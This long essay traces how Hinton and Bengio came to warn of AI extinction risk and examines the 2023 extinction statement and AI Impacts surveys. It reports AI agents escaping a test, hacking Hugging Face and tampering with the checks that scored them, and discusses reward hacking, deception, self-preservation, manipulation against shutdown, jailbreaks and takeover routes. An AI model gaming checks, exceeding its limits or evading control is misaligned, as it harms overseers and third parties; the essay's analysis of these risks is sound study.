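Hinton accepts that AI systems have no built-in drives like those that lead people to look for food and stay alive. At the May 2023 conference, he said he worried that people would let them create their own subgoals, since a system that can break a task into parts is more efficient. A capable system would soon make control a subgoal. He gave Lazarus the example of a baby in a highchair who keeps dropping a spoon so that its mother will pick it up. The baby is trying to control her, because control makes its other goals easier to achieve.

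Bostrom and Russell had published a similar argument about instrumental goals years earlier. Hinton added the argument about computation, which gives a reason to expect the danger sooner.

LeCun told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that he completely disagreed that machines would dominate people "simply because they are smarter", as Smithsonian Magazine reported. Hinton's argument depends on subgoals as well as intelligence. When Lazarus asked whether AI systems would necessarily want more power, Hinton also argued from evolution that if several highly capable systems existed, one that was better at copying itself would displace the others, and being nice to humans might not help it do so. Competition could therefore give AI the drive that LeCun says it lacks.

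That could happen only if the systems could copy themselves freely. At present companies decide which models to copy, and they have reasons to choose ones that customers find helpful. The evolutionary argument mostly describes what could happen after people lost control of copying, and is less useful for explaining how they would lose it.

Lazarus also asked why people couldn't unplug a dangerous system. Hinton answered by paraphrasing HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He gave a more serious answer at the conference, where he said that a system that had learned from every novel and from Machiavelli would be very good at manipulating people, and could get them to do whatever it couldn't do itself.

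The weak point in the argument is the step from "control would be useful" to "the system will pursue it". A system with a narrow task and an hour to finish it may gain little from power, and its training may discourage it from trying. Hinton doesn't claim to have justified this step. He told The New Yorker, in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, that the research question was how to prevent AI systems from ever wanting control, and that "nobody knows the answer". Not knowing how to prevent this is a good reason for concern, but it doesn't show that AI systems will want control.

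In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped from an OpenAI cybersecurity test and hacked the company Hugging Face. Hinton said such things "used to be the domain of science fiction", according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*. The break-in is better evidence than a baby with a spoon because real systems exceeded the limits people had set for them, though hacking during a hacking test is still far from trying to gain lasting power.

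### Leaving Google

When Metz's article broke the news that Hinton had left Google, Hinton tweeted the same day to object to the suggestion that he had left in order to criticise the company. Many people have that impression. The article described him as joining "a growing chorus of critics" of companies that were racing toward danger.

He gave Lazarus three reasons for leaving Google. At 75 he found it harder to remember the details that technical work requires. He wanted to praise Google's conduct, and thought people would be more likely to believe him if he no longer worked there. He also wanted to avoid the self-censorship he thought came with working for any organisation. In 2025 he told the Financial Times that his departure had been more about retirement than fear of reprisal, as the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος (2025) reported.

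Metz wrote that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had resigned. After resigning, Hinton warned about the technology but defended Google. He told Lazarus that Google had held back its chatbots while it led the field, and had "no choice" but to release them once OpenAI had given ChatGPT to Microsoft. He blamed competition between companies and between countries, and saw no chance of a pause for the same reason.

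### What his percentages mean

In March 2023 CBS News asked Hinton how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, and he said only that it was "not inconceivable". When Lazarus pressed him for a number that May, he said 50%. He reasoned that someone who understands very little about two alternatives should treat them as equally likely. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference, and its weakness is that the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If the options are that AI kills everyone, that it takes over but leaves survivors, and that it does neither, the principle gives a one in three chance of extinction.

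Since then, he has most often put the risk at 10 to 20%. In December 2024 he gave that as the chance of extinction within three decades, up from his earlier figure of 10%, according to the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet (2024). When the BBC's Newsnight asked him in September 2026 about a single decade, he replied that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reported. A 10% risk in each of three decades would total about 27%, so the two estimates are consistent only if the risk is lower after the first decade.

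Hinton doesn't intend the figure to be precise. In Vienna in October 2026, he told journalists that it conveyed a serious possibility, and that people would probably be fine if they did the right things. News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*, which reported his remarks, noted that the number has no firm statistical basis. That month he also responded to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who had attacked his record as a forecaster. According to Constantin's *'We're creating alien beings'* (2026), Hinton said that he was describing a risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

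The comparison shows why a 10% risk would justify action, but it gives no reason to think the risk is 10%. Someone who refuses to board a bus also gives up little, whereas Hinton expects AI to bring large benefits in medicine and elsewhere. His percentages are best read as a summary of how worried he is, and they add nothing to the two arguments behind them.

### From mother and baby to maternal AI

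In 2023 Hinton returned to his 2015 example of a baby controlling its more intelligent mother. He told Lazarus that he knew of no other case in which something less intelligent controls something more intelligent. He didn't find the example reassuring, because he expected the gap in intelligence between people and AI to be much larger than the one between a baby and its mother.

In 2025 he turned the example into a proposal that developers should try to give AI something like a mother's instincts. In an interview for TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he described such instincts as key to preventing a takeover. In September 2026 he told NDTV, in *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, that companies should spend a lot of money to find out whether they could create AIs that "always like us more than they like themselves".

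The proposal accepts that AI will become more intelligent than people and tries to change its goals. But a good mother doesn't obey her baby; she decides when it eats and where it sleeps. If the plan worked, people would be safe because AI systems cared about them, even if people could no longer control those systems. A caring system would also have a reason to gain power, which it could use to protect people. And developers would still have to solve the alignment problem, because they would have to make the system care about the right things.

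Hinton had some practical suggestions by the time he spoke in Vienna. Developers train models on almost everything, he said, including material that teaches them to imitate psychopaths. They then suppress the bad tendencies with human feedback, which he compared to painting over a rusty car. He suggested teaching AI good behaviour first, from carefully chosen data, and showing it bad behaviour only once it could recognise it as bad. He also wants governments to regulate AI at least as strictly as new medicines. On 13 October 2026 he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack.

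In interviews that November, he was gloomier about the near future. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that he expected an AI "Chernobyl" that year or the next, such as a cyberattack that cut off power or brought down the financial system. He thought the world could recover from it and that it might make governments pay attention. Heute's *Nobelpreisträger schockt* reported that he told the Austrian newspaper Die Presse he expected to live to see superintelligence and put humanity's chance of survival at 80 to 90%, which implies the same 10 to 20% risk. In 2023 he had told Lazarus that working on AI was "a wise decision at the time". Three years later, he still rejected the label "doomer" but suggested that humanity might have been better off if nobody had developed AI.

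## Why Bengio changed his mind

Bengio reached much the same conclusion as Hinton in the same spring, but by a different argument. Hinton had come to think that digital systems might learn better than brains. Bengio mainly argued that nobody could show that superhuman AI was far away or that it would be safe, and that the possible harm was too great to risk. He also gave more weight than Hinton did to the danger that people would deliberately use AI to do harm.

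### From ChatGPT to the essay on rogue AI

In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that ChatGPT had made him realise AI was moving much faster than he and his colleagues had expected. Until then he had held a view close to Ng's, that superhuman AI was too remote to prepare for usefully. In Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from June 2023, an imaginary sceptic asks whether anyone could have written airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers. "I used to think exactly like this", Bengio replied. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, he had shortened his forecast for superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20. He called the new range a 95% confidence interval, which is surprisingly precise given that his case rests on uncertainty. Elsewhere in the FAQ he wrote that superhuman AI could still be decades away.

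Bengio's first public step was to sign the open letter calling for a pause, on 29 March, according to Mila. He gave his reasons in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, where he said he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier. He mainly feared that people would use chatbots for political manipulation and that a few companies or countries would gain too much power. He also mentioned AI systems that cause harm against their programmers' intentions, but said this risk was harder to predict. He distanced himself from "long-termism", the view that people should give great weight to the far future. He wrote that long-term risks mattered, but that "the longer the time horizon, the more uncertain these risks are", and that harm to people alive today was more tangible.

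In early May, after Hinton's departure from Google became public, Bengio sounded more reserved than Hinton. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* described his view as "more neutral" and quoted his remark that "excessive fear can be paralyzing". But the difference was mostly in tone, because in the same remarks he said he had seen no solid argument that ruled out risks as large as the ones Hinton had in mind. Fortune (2023) reported that on 3 May he told the Associated Press he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns. On 18 May, *A.I. pioneer Yoshua Bengio says Big Tech's arms race threatens* (Bove, 2023) reported his warning about a threat to truth. He published "How Rogue AIs may Arise" four days later.

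By early May, Bengio already accepted that the risk could be as large as Hinton feared, so he probably didn't become alarmed in just three weeks. The essay added an account of how a catastrophe could happen. Bengio thanked Hinton, among others, for comments on a draft, so the two men's reversals were not fully independent.

### The argument, step by step

Bengio defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system whose behaviour could do catastrophic harm to a large share of humanity. He started from his two hypotheses, that brains are biological machines and that a computer with human learning ability would surpass people, and drew three claims from them:

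1. People could build a superintelligent AI that sets and pursues its own goals.
2. Such a system would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
3. People could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they knew the principles behind superintelligence.

The two hypotheses are mostly empirical. Biologists broadly agree that the brain is a complex machine, and engineers already train large networks on many computers at once. The first hypothesis also includes the philosophical assumption that intelligence is a kind of computation. Bengio extends this assumption to consciousness, but the argument about danger doesn't depend on that.

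Bengio gets from the hypotheses to an AI with its own goals by pointing out that researchers already use reinforcement learning to train systems that pursue goals with some success. He assumes these methods would still work when combined with superintelligence, which nobody had tested.

Bengio says the claim about which systems are potentially rogue is basically a consequence of his definitions, which depend mostly on the word "could". A superintelligent system might never hurt anyone and still be potentially rogue, because nothing guaranteed that it wouldn't. The final claim adds one more piece of evidence, that two decades of alignment research had not produced a reliable method.

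This makes the argument hard to reject, but it also means the argument establishes only a possibility. The rest of the essay addresses whether anyone would build a dangerous system and what it would then do.

### Four ways a rogue system could arise

The most direct way for a dangerous AI to arise is for someone to build one on purpose. Few people want to destroy humanity, and those who do generally lack the means. Nuclear weapons take huge amounts of money and expertise, and each bomb destroys a city or a region at most. Bengio feared that cheaper hardware and freely available models would give many more people access to a much more destructive tool. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests, but users found ways around the restrictions within months.

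A system could also become dangerous because people specified its goal badly. One of Bengio's examples is companies that exploit loopholes in the law. Another is wireheading, a term from experiments in which an animal presses a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of its brain and eventually dies because it stops eating. An AI system that gained control of its own reward signal might similarly put that signal ahead of everything else, including any rule against harming people.

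Instrumental goals could cause harm even when the original goal is clear. Bengio imagines a military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computer networks. More data and experience would help it do the task, and it might treat people as obstacles.

The last route is selection pressure. Companies and armies compete, their engineers constantly make small changes to AI systems, and other developers copy the versions that work best. More autonomous systems can learn faster and gather information for themselves, so they would tend to spread even if nobody wanted AI in general to become autonomous. Bengio's version of this argument has people copying the systems, rather than the systems copying themselves as in Hinton's, which helps explain how people could lose control in the first place.

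These routes call for different remedies. Making an AI perfectly obedient would prevent many accidents, but a murderous customer could still order it to kill people, so Bengio's proposals went well beyond engineering. He thought a ban on autonomous systems more powerful than GPT-4 would be "a good start". He also called for mental health care across the planet and much less inequality, partly to reduce the number of people who might want to use AI for mass murder. He rejected a world government that watched every citizen, because he expected its main goal to be staying in power.

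### Would other AI systems protect us?

Some readers objected that the argument leaves out the defenders. By the time anyone can build a superintelligent rogue system, other people may have AI systems that are nearly as capable, and could use them to find and stop it. The rogue system would have to defeat a humanity better equipped than it was in 2023. Bengio's essay does not directly answer this objection.

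A month later, the FAQ made room for defences. Bengio asked readers to estimate four probabilities, assuming no relevant change in regulation:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if A is true, someone will tell such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- C: if A is true, someone will give an AI instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
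- D: if A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The approximate risk is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The bracketed term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. Bengio notes that someone had already told an AI agent called Chaos-GPT to destroy humanity, as a joke, so B looks close to certain once many people have access. The risk is then roughly P(A) × (1 − P(D)). If A has a 50% chance, the risk is 5% when defences are 90% likely to hold and 25% when they are only 50% likely to hold. Most of the disagreement is therefore about when superhuman AI will arrive and how good the defences will be.

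Bengio added that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much, but this is true only if misuse was unlikely even with the wider access. Suppose each person with access has a one in 100,000 chance of misusing the system. Among a million people, someone almost certainly will misuse it. Among 1,000 people, the chance that someone will is about 1%, so the risk has fallen by a factor of about 100, which is still a very large reduction.

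Bengio agreed that a large and varied set of safe AI systems should help to counter a rogue one of comparable intelligence, but somebody would first have to learn how to build safe systems. He was most worried that one group would discover a better algorithm, train it with existing data and computing power, and suddenly have a system far ahead of any defender's. He wanted international organisations to develop the most powerful systems, including a safe superhuman AI for defence. He thought rogue developers would probably have less money and fewer top scientists.

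He gave another answer a year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024). He argued that even if most AI systems were good, attackers might have the advantage. An attacker could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it all at once, and the disease would spread while defenders were still looking for a cure. Armies rarely use such weapons because their own side could catch the disease, but an AI system could not catch it.

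This reply is better than the one about a sudden jump because it works even if all the AI systems are equally capable. But defenders could start before an attack, using AI to detect new pathogens early and prepare treatments, as Bengio had suggested in the FAQ. A system trying to preserve itself would also have a reason to wait, because it would need people to run power stations and make computer chips, at least until robots could do the work. A system carrying out a suicidal person's instructions might have no such reason, so the point about biological weapons supports Bengio's fear of misuse more than his fear of loss of control.

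### Deciding under uncertainty

Bengio uses Hinton's argument about digital computers, and in the FAQ he refers readers to one of Hinton's talks. But his case doesn't depend on backpropagation being better than the brain's way of learning. In 2024 he argued that an AI would only need to match the best human AI researchers, since a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it and use them to build something better.

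By emphasizing misuse, Bengio also avoids the weak point in Hinton's argument, which is the inference that a system will pursue control because control would be useful. If a person tells a capable system to kill people, Bengio doesn't have to explain how the system got that goal.

In the 2024 essay, Bengio wrote that nobody knew how to make a superintelligent system behave as its developers intended, or when such a system would arrive. His central argument was that, since the harm could include the death of everyone, people should have very strong evidence before they concluded that there was nothing to worry about. He found that most of the reassuring arguments were intuitions and didn't come close to meeting this standard.

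Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of hell outweighs any earthly sacrifice. They object that an infinite loss could justify anything, however small its probability. Bengio replied that the probability isn't tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. The loss doesn't have to be infinite either. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so an expensive precaution could be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk only slightly.

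The 5% figure summarizes a set of personal judgements. Bengio trusts it about as much as economists' long-term forecasts, and he says it isn't enough by itself to decide policy. The harder problem is choosing a precaution that works. If one country slowed down and its rivals didn't, it would suffer the drawbacks and might not be any safer. Bengio admits that AI treaties are hard to verify because software is easy to change and hide, and he suggests chips that would run only approved code. His argument gives governments a good reason to look for precautions, but the benefits of each one still have to outweigh its drawbacks.

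Bengio began to treat uncertainty differently in 2023. When he explained that spring why he had signed the pause letter, he treated uncertainty as a reason to give distant risks less weight. By June he distinguished "unlikely" from "uncertain", and wrote that if a scenario was plausible but its details were unclear, people should work to clarify them. His shorter forecast probably explains part of this change, because a risk that might arrive in five years is no longer distant.

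### The Safety Report and LawZero

Bengio took his case to governments soon after he published the FAQ. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), prepared for a US Senate subcommittee that July, he said that many top researchers, "including us three" (Bengio, Hinton and LeCun), had revised their estimates of when AI would match humans across a broad range of abilities. LeCun could therefore accept that progress had been faster than expected and still reject the warning about extinction.

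In late 2023 Bengio began chairing what is now the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on the risks of advanced AI. By July 2024, he wrote, it involved more than 70 experts and a panel from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The report covers disagreements among experts as well as agreement, so his chairing it doesn't mean the other contributors share his views.

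He also redirected his own research. He told CBS News in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that he had spent most of his time making AI more intelligent and applying it to problems such as disease and climate change, and that he now worked on making it safe. He also said he should have seen the most serious risks earlier.

Bengio became more worried when California blocked SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law. He took this as a sign of growing apathy among governments, according to Bend Bulletin's *AI deceives to survive. Does anybody care?* (2025). His worry also grew as researchers found more evidence of AI systems lying, cheating and acting to preserve themselves. He cited this evidence when he launched LawZero, a non-profit research organisation, in June 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

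LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI. An ordinary AI agent chooses actions to reach a goal. Scientist AI would have no goals in the outside world and would only estimate the probability that an answer is true, given the question and all the available data. It could act as a guardrail for an agent. The agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that probability was too high.

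Bengio had already argued in the rogue-AI essay that the safest AI would have "no agency at all", but he knew this wouldn't solve the whole problem. In the FAQ he pointed out that a programmer could write a simple program that repeatedly asks a harmless AI what to do next and then does it. Auto-GPT, an early agent, had turned ChatGPT into an autonomous system this way. A guardrail also depends on accurate estimates, which may be least reliable for new kinds of action, where a mistake could do the most damage.

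### When training rewards undetected cheating

On 11 September 2026, two months after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, Bengio published *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* He argued that the way companies train AI may cause this behaviour. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, which leads it to reproduce some of the writers' goals. They then use reinforcement learning to make highly rated behaviour more likely. Some ratings come from people, and others from AI systems that predict what people would approve of.

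People can approve of something because they have missed what is wrong with it. If a model cheats and nobody notices, training makes the cheating more likely. If someone does notice, training makes that behaviour less likely, but the model may learn to avoid only the cheating that people can detect. Trainers who think they are rewarding one behaviour may be rewarding another, as Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)* put it in a discussion of the essay.

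A model has the most to gain from cheating on hard tasks, which are often the hardest for people to check. Suppose it gets 1 point for apparent success, nothing for failure, and loses 1 point if someone catches it cheating. If it can solve a task honestly 10% of the time, honest work scores 0.1 points on average. If cheating always looks like success unless someone catches it, it scores more than this whenever the chance of getting caught is below 45%. On a task the model can solve honestly 80% of the time, a 10% chance of getting caught is enough to remove the advantage.

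The Hugging Face attack fits this account. Agents found ways to change the files or programs that determined whether they had succeeded, according to *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026), an Italian summary of the essay. Bengio connects this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. His account also gives one answer to a question Hinton left open, which is why an AI system would pursue control and not merely benefit from it. If control over the scoring raises scores, training can reinforce attempts to get it. But Bengio presents these explanations as hypotheses, and an agent that tampers with a test may have no tendency to seek power outside it.

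He later compared current AI training to paying drivers for arriving early while using speed detectors to enforce the limit. Drivers learn where the detectors are, and the cleverest might hack them. He told CBS News that the attack had made him expect serious trouble sooner, so LawZero had turned to shorter-term goals. It now wants to show that training AI differently would not lead almost systematically to cheating.

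In November 2026, Booth's *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior* reported on other researchers' study of a promising technique that discourages cheating by changing how developers train models. If the technique works on the most capable systems, it will support Bengio's view that training is a large part of why models cheat, but it may also let companies reduce cheating without adopting Scientist AI.

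## The 2023 extinction statement and how far it spoke for the field

Eight days after Bengio published his essay on rogue AI, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, with Bengio and Hinton among the signatories. The one-sentence statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the time the Center for AI Safety released it on 30 May 2023. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Russell, his textbook co-author Peter Norvig, and Sutskever also signed, but LeCun did not. Other signatories were philosophers, climate scientists and specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology. The centre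 says staff verified signatories by email or personal contact.

The centre wanted to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took those risks seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If most researchers in a department worry about extinction but each expects the others to laugh, a confidential poll could show them how many colleagues share the worry. A public list would also show them which colleagues do, and each can assume that the others have read the same names.

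Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private. He thought even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". This fits what Russell had reported years earlier about senior colleagues who worried privately. The centre could bring such concerns into the open even if most of the field didn't share them, because a few hundred respected names can make a worry respectable.

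### What a signature commits someone to

Signatories agreed that AI might cause human extinction and that the chance was large enough to deserve worldwide effort. They did not have to agree on how likely extinction was, when it might happen, what would cause it or what anyone should do about it. The statement listed the risk from AI "alongside" nuclear war without claiming that the two risks are equally large.

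Someone who put the risk at 1%, which would amount to 80 million expected deaths, could honestly sign the statement, and so could someone who put it at 50%. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

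Someone who put the risk of extinction from AI at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both agree with the statement, but they would probably want very different things. At 1%, it might seem reasonable to keep building AI while spending much more on safety research, but at 50% it is hard to see how any benefit could justify continuing. The statement did not oblige anyone to stop, so the company leaders who signed could agree with it and keep building AI.

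Roose noted that few signers of the March 2023 pause letter came from the leading AI laboratories. A researcher at OpenAI who signed it would have been asking her own employer to stop its main project. The heads of three leading laboratories signed the May statement partly because it contained no demands on them. Hendrycks gained wider agreement by leaving out most of what people disagreed about.

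### A list without a denominator

A list of signatories, however impressive, does not show what share of a field agrees with a statement. That would require knowing how many people had the chance to sign and how many of them refused. Some researchers who did not sign the 2023 statement disagreed with it, but others may never have seen it, may have disliked the organisers or may never sign open letters.

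The number of signatories is weak evidence of how much of the field agreed with the statement. Later in 2023, the research project AI Impacts found contact details for around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Even if all 350 of the original signatories had belonged to that group, they would have made up less than 2% of it. Nearly all the others could have agreed with the statement or thought it absurd.

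The list of signatures is better evidence for the weaker conclusion that the experts' warnings "should be taken seriously". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites it for this purpose. For that conclusion, it is enough that many well-informed people hold the view, and the list shows that they do. Alexander had collected examples of such researchers in 2015, but he had to search for them, and until May 2023 someone could still say that no leading AI researcher feared extinction.

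A survey can measure what proportion of a defined group agrees with the statement, which a list of signatories can't. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) found that around 40% of students agreed with the statement's exact wording, and that those who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree. These students aren't AI researchers, however.

### The criticisms in 2023

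Some critics suspected the companies' motives. A chief executive who warns that his product could end the world also tells investors that it is extremely powerful. In the same month, Altman had supported licensing for companies that build the largest models. According to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’*, opponents thought licences could give a few companies a de facto monopoly on AI development.

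Hendrycks said that executives were finally admitting what they had long said in private. This partly answers the suspicion of a commercial motive, though outsiders could not check the private conversations. The list of signatories is a better answer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* emphasises that many of them were independent of industry. Hendrycks had also shown the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, before it reached employees at the laboratories. A commercial motive is a good reason to discount Altman's signature as evidence, but it does little to explain why a retired professor or a climate scientist would sign.

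Others complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. According to IT Brew, an analysis by the Tow Center, which studies journalism at Columbia University, found that coverage of AI gave too much space to existential risk and too little to problems such as inequality. Hendrycks had anticipated this complaint in the press release, where he named malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks and said governments and industry "also" had to confront the threat to human existence. A person can consistently worry about both, but newspapers and legislators have limited time. The signatories didn't say what should get less attention, so they left the complaint mostly unanswered.

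The sentence also leaves out how AI would cause extinction. Roose observed that researchers who feared large disruptions "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen". Hendrycks said he had kept the statement short on purpose, to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and remedies. He didn't want to push for "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because that would dilute the message.

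Longer accounts existed, and Bengio had just published one. But because of Hendrycks's choice, nobody can count the signatures as votes for a particular argument. Even Hinton and Bengio stressed different dangers, and another signatory might have had only engineered diseases in mind.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran an early survey of opinion in the field in 2012 and 2013, a decade before the statement. They wrote to 549 people in four groups: attendees of two conferences, members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most cited authors in AI. The 170 people who replied were asked what the long-run effect on humanity would be if machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. On average, they gave an 18% chance that it would be "extremely bad", meaning an existential catastrophe. The average among the 29 respondents from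 the most-cited group was 8%. The conferences were about the theory of AI or building general AI, so their attendees were probably more interested in the question than most researchers.

AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has run a more systematic series of surveys. In 2016 its team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015. Respondents divided 100% probability among five possible outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They ranged from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability was 20% for the best outcome, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes, and 5% for the worst.

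From 2022, AI Impacts also asked directly about extinction. In the main version of the question, respondents gave the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The table shows the answers to this version for the three latest surveys and the "extremely bad" share for the earlier two.

| Survey | Invited | Replies | Median | Mean |
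|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 549 | 170 (31%) | – | 18% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (22%) | 5% | – |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 (17%) | 5% | 15.7% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 (10%) | 10% | 18.3% |

The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The most recent survey received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The team didn't publish those results until September 2026.

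The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more, according to figures in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. He concluded that the field "can't agree on anything".

### Whether opinion moved in 2023

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and again in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% both times and that the mean rose by only half a percentage point. AI Impacts widened its pool from two publication venues to six between the surveys, but said that this made little difference to the answers about extinction.

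Respondents did expect high-level machine intelligence sooner than before, moving the year by which they gave it an even chance of existing from about 2060 to 2047. Hinton and Bengio had also shortened their forecasts, but they had become much more alarmed, while the typical researcher gave the same probability of extinction as before. The main question about extinction has no deadline, so someone who always expected such machines to arrive eventually has no reason to raise her answer just because they may arrive sooner. But the two laureates' public reversals were not part of a general rise in estimates of the risk that year.

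By December 2024 the median had doubled from 5% to 10%. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), published by the Hungarian news site Portfolio, presented the results as evidence that fear of losing control was not limited to a few loud insiders. The doubling probably exaggerates the change. People like round numbers, so the median can double when a small share of respondents move from just below 10% to just above it. In 2023, AI Impacts found that between a third and a half of respondents gave 10% or more, depending on the question. In 2024, 51% did. The average across all versions of the question rose only from about 16.6% to 18.2%.

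These answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they can't show how researchers reacted to the attack on Hugging Face or to anything else in 2026.

### How the wording affects the answers

AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of several versions of the extinction question. One version asked only about catastrophes caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The general version covered these along with other catastrophes caused by AI, so its probability should be at least as high. Yet in 2023 the 661 people who saw the narrower version gave a median of 10%, while the 1,321 who saw the general one gave 5%. This is probably because naming a specific cause makes a scenario easier to imagine, so it seems more likely.

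The forecasts are similarly inconsistent. In December 2024 respondents gave even odds that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked other respondents when every occupation would be automatable, the date was 2098. According to Portfolio, the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

Karger and colleagues (2023), whose work AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses, found an even larger effect. When they gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X", estimates of extinction risk fell by almost six orders of magnitude. If AI researchers responded the same way, a 5% answer might reflect little more than a habit of picking whole percentages.

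Grace doubts that people who answered 5% meant something like one in a million. She argues that someone who meant that and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%. She adds that many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be odd if only the people near 5% were confused. Her argument is convincing about the general pattern of the results, but it gives less reason to trust the difference between 5% and 10%, which is smaller than the effect of a change in wording.

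Hendrycks's sentence mentions only extinction, while AI Impacts asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Nobody knows how respondents split their 5% between the two. Some mentioned other outcomes in their written comments, and Grace suspects that literal extinction accounts for a small part of the total. Reporting that researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction would therefore overstate what they said.

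### People who did not reply

In 2023, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey did not take part. A reader who commented on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that researchers who weren't worried may never have opened the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, opened it but declined to take part, and told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from the "AI-doomer" perspective.

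Self-selection can greatly affect the answers to this question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when organisers of an event at Harvard put nearly the same question to the audience before it began, the average answer was 50.5%. People who choose to spend an evening hearing about extinction are not a random sample, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

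AI Impacts tried to prevent this. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and the team paid respondents $50. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, which means few people quit when they saw the word "extinction". The most useful check concerned respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, and activists who rushed to fill in the survey can't have produced that figure.

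This check is less helpful with people like Dietterich, who didn't respond because they disliked the questions. Grace estimates, very informally, that they might account for a tenth of non-respondents. Other biases could push the result the other way. Researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, though such people could expect either great benefits or great danger.

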